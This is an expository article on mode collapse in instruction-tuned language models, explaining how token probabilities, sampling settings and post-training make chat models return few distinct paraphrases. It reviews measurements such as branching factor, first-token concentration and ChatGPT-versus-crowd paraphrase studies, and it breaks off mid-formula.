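# Why instruction-tuned language models give so few different paraphrases, and what this means for sampling

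## How a language model chooses one wording among many

A paraphrase restates a sentence in other words and keeps its meaning. Most sentences allow a great many of them. Take "The storm forced the airline to cancel every evening flight." A competent writer could turn it into any of these:

- Because of the storm, the airline cancelled all its evening flights.
- The airline called off every flight that evening on account of the storm.
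- The storm left the airline no choice but to scrap its evening flights.
- Bad weather made the airline drop its whole evening schedule.

Suppose someone sends the original to a chat model a hundred times, each time with the same request for a paraphrase. The model will tend to return one sentence over and over, sometimes with a word or two changed, and most of the good alternatives will never turn up. Human writers would also produce some of the four more often than others, because some wordings come to mind more easily, but their choices would usually be much less uneven. The reasons lie partly in how language models produce text and partly in how developers train them.

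The fourth paraphrase is looser than the others because "bad weather" is vaguer than "storm", so whether it counts depends on the definition of a paraphrase. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) requires the same meaning but allows different words and grammatical structure. According to *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), no definition is universally accepted, and several require only approximately the same meaning. Any estimate of how many good paraphrases a model misses therefore depends somewhat on how closely the meanings must match.

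### From tokens to whole sentences

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It takes the prompt (the text that the user sends) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. Repeating these steps produces the text called the completion.

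The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities along the way, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a completion of tokens x₁ to xₙ after a given prompt:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If each token in a twelve-token paraphrase has a probability of 0.7 at its turn, this product is about 1.4 per cent, and the paraphrase would appear once or twice in a hundred calls. If each probability is 0.95 instead, the product is 54 per cent, so the same wording would make up more than half of all the answers even though no single token is certain.

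The output distribution is the full set of probabilities that a model gives to all possible completions of one prompt, and the mode is the most probable completion in it. Nobody can write this distribution out, since even a short sentence has far too many possible forms, so researchers usually estimate its shape from samples. A common summary is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, in bits or nats. Two equally probable options have an entropy of one bit. If one of the two has a probability of 95 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. (The branching factor, which turns the average entropy per token into an effective number of plausible next tokens, belongs with the closer look at single steps.)

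The wording also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same completion every time. That completion may not be the most probable one overall, because a slightly less probable first word can lead to a more probable sentence. Sampling instead draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so two identical requests can receive different answers.

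Temperature changes the probabilities before a token is drawn. The model first gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The software divides every score uᵢ by the temperature T, and the probability of token i becomes exp(uᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ/T) over all tokens j. If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 95 per cent at temperature 1, 82 per cent at temperature 2 and 99.8 per cent at temperature 0.5. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it, but the order of the tokens never changes.

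Top-p sampling draws the next token only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, after rescaling those probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because unrestricted sampling from the language model GPT-2 drifted into incoherence. They traced this to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have substantial probability. The method can also exclude good paraphrases. If p is 0.9 and the most likely token has a probability of 95 per cent, that token is the only one in the set and is always chosen, even when another token would lead to a perfectly good wording.

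### Base models and chat models

Developers train an instruction-tuned model, or chat model, in two phases. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into one that answers requests.

Lambert shows the difference by giving two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, gambling legislation and a note on the Gregorian calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. A base model continues a prompt as if it were the start of a document, and many documents could start that way, whereas a chat model responds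 as if the prompt were a question with an answer.

Post-training usually has three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to example requests, and so teaches the basic format of a reply.
- Preference training moves the model towards answers that raters like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices and scores new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer.
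- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics or code.

Each of these has its own training objective, and the objectives differ in how strongly they favour a single wording.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate models for all of these stages, which makes their model family a convenient test bed. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the base phase took about 47 days and post-training about nine, so any effect of post-training on variety arises in a comparatively short time. Late in the base phase, the developers deliberately mixed in instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A base model trained this way has already been exposed to many requests and answers. Comparing it with its chat version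 therefore measures what post-training adds, but not the earlier effect of the instruction data.

### What "mode collapse" means

This narrowing is usually called mode collapse, a term borrowed from image generation. A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the design, describes a failure it calls "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on these networks describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the images differ but share a colour scheme or texture, or show the same dog from several angles. Paraphrases that differ by one synonym are roughly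 the equivalent in text.

The analogy describes the symptom better than the cause. Image generators of this type collapse because their two networks compete, and the post-training described above involves no such competition. These generators also don't compute explicit probabilities, so one can only detect the collapse by looking at many images. A language model computes a probability for every token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can see the concentration before drawing any samples.

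Collapse has to be measured against some standard, since a model that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed. Skobelev and Fithian (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the term for outputs that are less diverse than responses from the population they should represent. They found that too much diversity also occurs, depending on the model and the dataset. Their definition works well where such a population exists, as with survey answers, but applying it to paraphrases of a particular sentence would first require collecting a large set from human writers. A more practical definition, and the relevant one here, is the concentration of the output distribution on one or a few completions when many would be acceptable. This definition leaves "acceptable" to judgement, which seems tolerable for ordinary sentences.

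Some narrowing is appropriate when a model paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, from "directed" generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input, as in translation. Paraphrasing is directed. Every paraphrase has to keep the facts that there was a storm and that the evening flights did not leave, so only the wording can vary.

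According to the online essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, the loss of variety persists partly because a person who asks once will notice nothing wrong. Post-training often makes the default answer better, and the loss shows only across a large body of outputs.

### Three ways of asking for several paraphrases

There is more than one way to get ten paraphrases from a chat model, and results from one method often do not apply to another.

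Repeated sampling, the most direct way to expose mode collapse, means sending the same prompt ten times and drawing one completion each time. The calls share no memory, so they all draw from the same output distribution. If one sentence has 54 per cent of the probability, about half the answers will be that sentence, no matter how many calls are made.

A list request asks for ten paraphrases in a single reply. The model conditions each new paraphrase on the ones it has already written and on the instruction to make them different. The token probabilities therefore differ from those in separate requests for one paraphrase each, even if the sampling settings are identical.

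Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) measured this contrast in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using simple categories instead of sentences. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, to output A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent. It gave A in all 200 separate calls. Across five such tasks, they measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match. The average distance was 0.52 with one answer per call and 0.03 with a list of example answers generated in a single call. Lists may help less with paraphrasing, because a model can produce seven As and three Bs more or less by counting, but no similar method exists for spreading ten sentences over the space of good wordings. Still, if a model repeats one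 answer when asked for a single answer at a time, that doesn't prove it lacks alternatives.

Practitioners already act on the difference. *Mind the Language Gap* (2025), a work on measuring bias across languages, requests all its paraphrases in one prompt to avoid the risk of similar outputs from separate requests. This is the stated reason for the design, not a measured result. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses a separate call to Claude 4.5 Sonnet for each of ten paraphrases but pastes the earlier ones into each new prompt. This behaves like a list request because the earlier wordings are part of the input.

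Diversity is also harder to measure when a model returns lists. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares single responses with lists of 2, 8 and 32, and pools the items from all the lists before measuring their diversity. The pooled figure is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the variety lies within each list or between them. For example, ten calls might return ten varied lists or the same varied list ten times.

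The third way is successive paraphrasing, which feeds each paraphrase back in as the next sentence to paraphrase. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran fifteen rounds with eight chat models on English sentences and found that the text mostly alternates between two forms instead of moving steadily away from the original wording. In one chain, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then "acts as a protection", then is a safeguard again. They attribute this to paraphrasing being reversible, since a sentence is always a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. Their procedure probably strengthened the effect, because they passed on the most probable of ten candidates at each round. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of loop over fifty rounds, with one small model entering a two-step cycle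 after a single step. It also finds that random sampling tends to delay or prevent such loops.

These chains measure something different from repeated sampling, because each round has a new prompt and therefore a new output distribution. Even if a model always gave the same answer to a given prompt, the text could still change a lot over fifty rounds.

### Variation in words and variation in meaning

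Two outputs can differ in wording, in meaning or in both. Lexical diversity is variation in words and phrasing, and researchers usually measure it by counting the distinct short word sequences in a set of outputs. Semantic diversity is variation in meaning. Researchers usually measure it by having a separate model convert each output into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers, and then averaging the distances between pairs of embeddings. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

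*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) illustrates the difference between varied wording and varied meaning with two sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. The replies in one set differ in meaning, and include "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?". The other set has five replies that are roughly paraphrases of each other, including "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Human judges easily told the two kinds of set apart, but they could not be separated by counting distinct word sequences.

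For most creative tasks, users want both lexical and semantic diversity, but a request for paraphrases asks for different wording with the same meaning. This distinction matters when reading the research because many studies of mode collapse report semantic measures. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through their training stages on fifteen tasks, with sixteen outputs per prompt. The average semantic distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the two fully post-trained versions, while lexical diversity held steady or rose. On story writing, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

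Taken at face value, this result is close to the goal of paraphrasing, which is to express one meaning in many wordings. That seems inconsistent with chat models repeating the same paraphrase. However, none of the fifteen tasks was paraphrasing, and a story leaves far more room for new phrases than a ten-word sentence about an airline does. The lexical measure also counts distinct phrases across the pooled outputs, so a base model that repeats itself within one long story would score low for that reason alone. A figure for semantic collapse should not be applied to paraphrases, where little variation in meaning is a success.

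Lexical diversity alone does not show that a model is paraphrasing. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found little agreement between measures of form and measures of content, and notes that a random set of sentences can look diverse on both. A model that answered each request with an unrelated sentence would score very well for variety without paraphrasing anything. A useful test of paraphrasing therefore has to check first that each output keeps the meaning of the original, then count the different wordings among those that do.

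## How probability narrows from token to token

Small differences in token probability have a large effect on whether a model repeats whole sentences. The table gives the probability of the likeliest text, for a twelve-token paraphrase and for a 200-token reply, when the top token has the same probability at every step:

| Probability of the top token at each step | Likeliest 12-token wording | Likeliest 200-token reply |
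|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 54% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 13% |

If the top token has a probability of 0.6 at each step of a twelve-token sentence, it is clearly the most likely choice each time, yet the sentence made up of those top tokens appears only about once in 460 calls. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 seems small at any one step, but it raises that sentence's share of answers from about half to almost nine in ten. Real probabilities vary along the sentence, and a single uncertain step can matter a lot. For example, eleven tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.5 give the whole sentence a probability of 45 per cent.

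The middle row also explains the near-repeats. Suppose the remaining 5 per cent at each step goes to one alternative, such as a synonym, and that choosing that alternative leaves the later probabilities unchanged. Then 54 per cent of the answers are the favourite sentence, 34 per cent differ from it in exactly one token, and 12 per cent differ in two or more.

For a 200-token reply at 0.95, the likeliest text turns up about once in 28,000 calls, so a search for identical replies would find almost nothing. But given the preceding text, the next twelve tokens still have a 54 per cent chance of following the most likely path. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) illustrates this by comparing many long outputs for the same prompt and looking for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that recur at the same point in at least a fifth of the outputs. Outputs from a model trained with RLHF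 shared several such passages, word for word and in the same order, while the base model's outputs shared none. Counting exact repeats is therefore sensible for paraphrases of one sentence, but it would miss most of the sameness in a set of essays.

### How many different answers to expect

Someone who sends the same request n times mostly wants to know how many different answers will come back. If wording i has probability pᵢ, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so it turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all wordings gives the expected number of distinct outputs:

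E[distinct outputs] = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a model can produce eleven wordings, one with a probability of 0.9 and ten with a probability of 0.01 each. Ten draws give about 2 distinct wordings on average. A second model that gives all eleven wordings equal probability would average about 6.8. Both models can produce the same wordings and differ only in how often they produce each one. The expected number of distinct wordings reaches ten after about 230 draws from the first model and about 25 from the second.

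The formula counts any difference as a new output. For the twelve-token sentence at 0.95, with one alternative per step, it predicts about five distinct outputs in ten draws, but most of these would differ from the most probable sentence by only one word.

### The branching factor

Entropy turns this unevenness into a single number. The exponential of the entropy in nats is the number of equally probable options that would be just as spread out. For the eleven equal wordings it is 11, and for the uneven set it is only 1.7. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, apply the same idea to each step of a reply. Their branching factor for a prompt x is

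B(x) = exp( H(Y₁ … Y_N | x) / N )

where H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. B is the effective number of plausible next tokens per step, and B to the power N is the effective number of whole completions. A step with two options at 95 and 5 per cent has a branching factor of about 1.22. At 1.2 per step, a twelve-token sentence has the equivalent of about nine equally likely wordings, and a 200-token reply has about 7 × 10¹⁵.

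An average of 1.2 can come from an even choice between two tokens at about one step in four and no choice at the others, so it does not mean that there is a little choice at every step.

Yang and Holtzman estimate H from samples. For short outputs they compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position of each sampled completion, and average these. For long outputs they use a cheaper estimate that needs only the probability of the sampled text. With M samples, where sample j is the text yⱼ and has Nⱼ tokens:

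B(x) ≈ exp( −(1/M) Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x) / Nⱼ )

This works because of the asymptotic equipartition property, a result from information theory. Over a long text, tokens that are more surprising than average and tokens that are less surprising cancel out, so the negative log-probability per token settles close to the average entropy. A twelve-token paraphrase is too short for this to happen. The recommendation is to compute exact entropies up to a cut-off between 20 and 50 tokens.

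The main experiments sample with top-p at 0.9 and compute entropy after that cut, so a step where one token has at least 90% probability counts as having zero entropy. The estimates also rise with the number of samples, because small samples miss rare continuations that lead to text with more possible next tokens. The absolute values are therefore lower bounds. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the sound comparison is between a base model and its own chat version, which share a tokenizer.

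### What the measurements show

Yang and Holtzman compared base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1. The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark), writing on a topic without using banned words, news articles, stories from a given plot, and continuations of random strings. They later added summarisation, multilingual prompts and two more model families, Qwen3 and Olmo 2.

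Overall, the chat versions had branching factors two to five times lower than the base versions. The gap was widest at the start of the reply, where the branching factor was about 12 for the base model and about 1.2 for the chat model. If these factors held for five tokens, the base model would have roughly 250,000 equally likely openings and the chat model about 2.5. Post-training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

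Some of that lost breadth was not useful. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given an instruction may repeat the question, make up further questions or add background instead of answering. Some of the base model's 12 options per step presumably lead to such text, which is of no use to someone who wants a paraphrase. The ratio of the two branching factors therefore overstates the loss of acceptable answers, by an amount that cannot be determined from the branching factors themselves.

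The gap also depends on the model, task and settings. It was smaller for Olmo 2 than for the Llama models. On science questions from MMLU, with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the chat version. The lower temperature narrows both distributions, and the worked examples probably remove much of the base model's uncertainty about what kind of text comes next.

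The branching factor counts tokens and ignores meaning, so a low value does not always mean similar outputs. Yang and Holtzman give the example of a step split evenly between two near-synonyms, which has a branching factor of 2 although the resulting texts are almost identical. Another step might give 99 per cent to one token and 1 per cent to a token that leads to a very different text. Its branching factor is close to 1, even though the two possible outputs have little in common. In their data, the branching factor had no consistent correlation with counts of distinct phrases. Ignoring meaning is less of a drawback for paraphrasing than for most tasks, but the measure still gives a swapped synonym as much weight as a restructured sentence.

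### Why a reply narrows as it goes on

The branching factor usually falls over the course of a reply in both base and chat models, so post-training cannot fully explain the decline. The decline also appears when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which gives the model no task.

To separate the two effects, Yang and Holtzman let models write a reply but replaced its first 30 or 60 tokens with random ones. The branching factor jumped at the point of substitution, then generally fell again as the models continued from their own text. This happened in both base and chat models, but the chat models stayed at a much lower level and narrowed again faster. Yang and Holtzman are cautious about one chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because its branching factor was already so low (1.1 to 1.4) that noise could distort the curve. They interpret the results to mean that a model's own growing text tends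 to narrow what comes next, while post-training sets how low the branching factor starts and how steeply it falls at first. They describe the decline as a tendency with local exceptions.

Within a single sentence, probability narrows partly because of ordinary grammar. A paraphrase of the airline sentence that begins "Because of the storm, the" has few good ways to continue. Most of the choice came earlier, when the paraphrase could still have begun with "The airline" or "Bad weather".

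### Why the opening matters most

Choosing a different word at the start of a paraphrase can change the whole construction, because every later token depends on that word, while a change at the end affects only one word.

Suppose two models can each open a paraphrase in four ways, and after each opening both complete one particular sentence with a probability of 0.9. If the first model chooses the four openings with equal probability, ten calls return an average of 3.7 of these four sentences. If the second chooses one opening 97 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent each, ten calls return an average of only 1.3. If the models are otherwise identical, their average branching factors over a twelve-token sentence differ by only 11 per cent. An average over the whole reply can therefore barely reflect a sharp loss of variety at the first step.

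Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how concentrated the probabilities for the first token are on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its top first token an average probability of 99.5 per cent, while the base version spread probability much more widely. The figure was 65 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller chat model from Alibaba, so the concentration varies a great deal between chat models.

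They then forced a different first token and let the model finish as usual. Gemma's chat model solved 96.66 per cent of the problems with its top-ranked first token and 96.63 per cent with its twentieth, which has a probability of about three in ten million. In the base version, the same substitution lowered accuracy from 70 to 55 per cent. The chat model's strong preference for one opening therefore had almost nothing to do with whether its answer was correct.

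Changing the first token also changed the rest of the text. Kim and No removed the first token from each answer before measuring semantic diversity, and answers that began with a token drawn with equal probability from the top twenty were still more varied than ordinary samples. The first token in these answers is typically a word such as "First", "Let" or "To", which carries little content. The first token of a paraphrase often restricts what follows more, since a word like "Because" already fixes part of the grammar. But if a chat model introduces its answer with "Here is a paraphrase:", near-certainty about "Here" doesn't limit the paraphrase, and the token that matters is the first one of the paraphrase itself.

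### Giving a base model a chat-style opening

If the opening matters this much, a base model should behave more like a chat model once it has the right first words. Lin and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. They checked how the base version of Llama-2-7b ranked each token in the chat version's answers, given the preceding text. Across 1,000 examples, 77.7 per cent of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. The two models differed most at early positions, and mainly on stylistic words such as "Thank" or "However".

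Post-training can greatly change how often a model repeats itself even when the top-ranked tokens stay nearly the same, because repetition depends on how probable those tokens are. Suppose each token in a twelve-token sentence has a probability of 0.6 in the base model and 0.95 in the chat model. Every token is the top choice in both models, but the full sentence makes up 0.2 per cent of the base model's answers and 54 per cent of the chat model's.

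*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested the idea more directly. A large base model wrote the answer, and whenever the probability of its top token fell below a threshold, a small chat model supplied the next word. In one example, Llama 2 70B on its own gave a wrong answer to a simple subtraction problem straight away. With a small chat model adding "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later, it worked through the steps and got the answer right. The small model supplied only about a tenth of the tokens, yet Gemma 2 27B's average score on eleven benchmarks rose from 12.4 to 70.3 per cent, close to the 74.4 per cent of its own chat version. These experiments used greedy decoding and measured quality, so they don't show how the method affects variety.

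In repeating the procedure, Yang and Holtzman had a base model, Llama 3 70B, write most of the text and had the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct insert single words where the base model was unsure. Most of the insertions came early in the reply. The branching factor fell faster than when the base model continued from its own text, although it fell more slowly on MMLU than on general instructions. Yang (2026) explains in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes the same study, that using a small helper model separates the effect of the inserted words from the helper's own ability.

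The proposed explanation is that base models already contain narrow, predictable continuations, and post-training steers them towards openings that lead to those continuations. The experiment supports this but probably exaggerates the effect. The helper takes over where the base model is least certain, so the procedure itself removes some of the steps where many next tokens were plausible. A cleaner test would supply only the first few words and let the base model generate the rest.

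Forcing variety later in a reply works less well. Yang and Holtzman took answers to MMLU questions from a Llama model trained to reason at length, cut them off at the 25th or the 200th token, and sampled new continuations. Accuracy dropped after both cuts, but Yang reports that majority votes over the new continuations were more accurate after the early cut. This favours branching near the start, at least for reasoning tasks.

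### Where reinforcement learning loses solutions

None of this shows whether a model can still continue from the openings it has stopped using. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers could identify the ones a model never produced. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, all solutions starting with "4 ×" are in one group.

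Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Between steps 50 and 275, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5 to 28.5 per cent, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 attempts fell from 34 to 11 per cent. The share also fell on the 58 problems that both versions solved, from 56 to 29 per cent, so the loss of harder problems does not fully explain the decline. In a separate public training run with a different algorithm, accuracy rose from 12 to 43 per cent and the share of solutions found fell from 47 to 27 per cent.

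Nearly all of the narrowing happened at the start of the solution. Zhou and Li compared the probabilities that an early and a late version of the model gave to valid solutions written by their program. Before the first arithmetic operator, log-probability dropped by an average of 4.5 nats per token, which makes each token about 90 times less probable. After the operator, the drop was 0.28 nats, a factor of about 1.3. The largest drop was at the first number, the token that most affects which route the solution takes. In the public run, the drop per token was about eleven times larger before the operator than after it.

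They then supplied the opening themselves, for instance "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model continue. The rate of valid solutions within the chosen group rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. Some rise was inevitable because the choice had already been made for the model. But at step 50, the same kind of opening led to a valid solution only 11.3 per cent of the time, so the later model had become better at finishing routes that it hardly ever started. For 28 groups that had disappeared from its 320 attempts, it reached a valid solution 53 per cent of the time when given the opening.

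This fits the idea that a chat model that keeps returning one paraphrase may still be able to write the others. It is only an analogy, because a number puzzle has a fixed set of right answers and very short solutions. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li found the same early narrowing, but errors later in the solution became a second obstacle. In one problem about baking cookies, the base model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After reinforcement learning, none of 64 answers did, and 53 set up the same equation.

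Recovering the lost solutions was harder than showing that they still existed. Asking the trained puzzle model for a different method raised the share of solutions found by only 1.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 added 1.6 points but reduced accuracy somewhat. Mixing some of the model's later layers with their weights from step 50 worked better, raising the share from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Dividing the attempts between the step-50 and step-275 versions added 10 points, but average accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

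The loss was also partly avoidable. When Zhou and Li used supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzle, the model found 47 per cent of all solutions after being shown one solution per problem and 77 per cent after being shown eight.

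## What experiments on paraphrasing show

The most direct test of mode collapse in paraphrasing would send the same request for a single paraphrase to a chat model and its base model a few hundred times each, then count the different wordings that keep the meaning. None of the experiments below has exactly this design. Some researchers asked for lists, some fed each paraphrase back into the model, and one used greedy decoding to get a single answer to each request. Their results still show limits on how concentrated the output distribution can be, and one of the feedback experiments includes something close to repeated sampling.

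### ChatGPT compared with crowd workers

An early experiment produced the result that seems hardest to reconcile with mode collapse. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2023) repeated a crowdsourcing study by Larson and colleagues, using OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo instead of human workers. The aim was to collect many phrasings of the same request to a bank, such as a question about opening hours, so that software could learn to recognise it.

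Cegin and colleagues used 30 starting sentences. Each worker wrote five paraphrases of a sentence, and the model received the equivalent instruction. In each of three rounds, the researchers drew 13 replies per sentence from the model at temperature 1. This produced 39 lists of five, or 195 paraphrases, for each sentence.

| | Crowd workers | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases collected | 6,091 | 5,850 |
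| Exact duplicates | 442 (7.3%) | 610 (10.4%) |
| Different words used | 946 | 1,218 |
| Average tree edit distance | 13.7 | 19.0 |

Tree edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's, so a higher average means more varied syntax. The model repeated itself somewhat more often than the workers did, but it used 29 per cent more words and a wider range of sentence structures. One of the researchers read all the model's paraphrases and judged them all valid. Cegin and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's paraphrases were more diverse than the crowd workers'.

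The set-up encouraged variety in two ways. The model wrote five paraphrases per reply, so the earlier ones were in its context when it wrote the later ones. The researchers also set a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the reply. Subtracting 1.5 from a score divides the token's odds by about 4.5. For example, a token with a probability of 95 per cent and a single alternative drops to 81 per cent once it has been used. But neither the earlier paraphrases nor the penalty carries over to the next reply, so they do little to stop 39 separate lists from starting with the same sentence.

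The number of duplicates limits how often that can have happened. The 610 duplicates average about 20 per starting sentence. If one paraphrase opened 21 of a sentence's 39 lists, it alone would account for 20 duplicates. So on average, one exact wording can have opened at most about 55 per cent of the lists. This rules out gpt-3.5-turbo almost always beginning with the same paraphrase. But the total is consistent with the model opening more than half of the lists for each sentence identically and never repeating anything else.

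The larger vocabulary is also compatible with concentration, because a word that occurs once in 5,850 paraphrases adds as much to the count as a word that occurs in half of them. The model's paraphrases were also longer on average, which leaves room for more words and tends to raise the tree edit distance. Some of the extra vocabulary was of doubtful value, since about 5 per cent of the paraphrases were oddly formal. One turned a bank into "an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters". Cegin and colleagues suspected that the formality came from the instruction to act as a crowd worker or from the language of formal documents. The presence penalty may also have contributed, since it makes "bank" less likely after its first use.

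The model also avoided slang and never replaced a name with an equivalent one, so "NY" stayed "NY" in every paraphrase. Human workers handled such substitutions well.

Falcon-40B-instruct, then a leading open model, did much worse with the same prompts and settings. Removing duplicates left 3,784 of its 5,850 outputs, a loss of 35 per cent. Another 887 were not valid paraphrases. Some were comments about being an AI language model, and others were replies to the sentence, such as asking which bank the customer meant. Both models had been trained to follow instructions, so the amount of repetition depends on the particular model.

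Cegin and colleagues did not test how many paraphrases of one sentence ChatGPT can produce before most new ones are duplicates. They suggest that a large enough crowd of people might outperform it at that point.

### Forbidding the obvious words

Larson and colleagues had also told some workers to avoid taboo words, which earlier paraphrases had overused. Cegin and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo the same taboo words, three per sentence in the second round and six in the third. They combined these two rounds with the unrestricted first round.

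Under the restrictions, the model's duplicates fell from 610 to 196, and its vocabulary grew from 1,218 to 1,656 words even after the researchers discarded every paraphrase that broke the rule. The crowd workers reached 1,487 words under the same restrictions. The model's syntax did not become more varied. Its average tree edit distance fell from 19.0 to 18.4, while the workers' rose from 13.7 to 15.5. The restrictions therefore changed the model's word choice more than its sentence structure.

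The model also broke the rule more often when given more taboo words, using a forbidden word in 9 per cent of paraphrases with three taboo words and in 17 per cent with six. Part of the drop in duplicates may come from using several prompts, whatever words they forbid. The 39 lists for each sentence came from three different prompts instead of one, and different prompts have different output distributions.

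*Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) tested taboo words on a larger scale, alongside two other crowdsourcing techniques: hints, which adds suggestions to the prompt, and chaining, which uses earlier paraphrases as new starting sentences. Taboo words produced more unique words than a stripped-down version of the same method in 19 of 30 cases. For hints and chaining the figure was only 8 of 30, and lexical diversity fell in more than half of the cases. The differences were not statistically significant. The gain from taboo words is therefore plausible, but less certain than the 2023 figures alone suggest.

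### Lists from other chat models

Chat models asked for a list of paraphrases also give more varied ones than older paraphrasing software. *SMCLM* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and Poświata, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini by asking for five paraphrases of each sentence in three collections: Quora questions, image captions and news text. It measured variety with self-BLEU, the overlap in short word sequences among the five paraphrases, so lower scores mean more variety. GPT-3.5 scored 42 and GPT-4o-mini scored 40. Two much smaller models that the researchers had trained specifically to paraphrase, based on T5 and GPT-2, scored 60 and 62, even though they used a decoding method designed to make the candidates differ.

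The comparison shows that a chat model can write five reasonably different versions of a sentence when the earlier ones are in its context. It doesn't show how post-training affected variety, because neither of the small models is the base version of a GPT chat model. It also can't show whether a second request would produce the same five.

Asking for more paraphrases does not seem to make them less like the original. *Mind the Language Gap* compared requests for two, five and ten paraphrases and found no significant difference in how closely they resembled the source sentence in wording or meaning. This does not show how varied the paraphrases were, because ten paraphrases can be equally far from the source and still differ from one another.

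### Measuring the two-step cycle

In successive paraphrasing, a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. If it falls into a loop, it receives the same few texts again and again, and its answers show how strongly it favours one paraphrase of each.

Wang and colleagues ran their main English test on 1,000 sentences, at a temperature of 0.6 and with top-p at 0.9. To measure the alternation they compared each text with the one from two rounds earlier:

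τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) × Σᵢ₌₃ᴹ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

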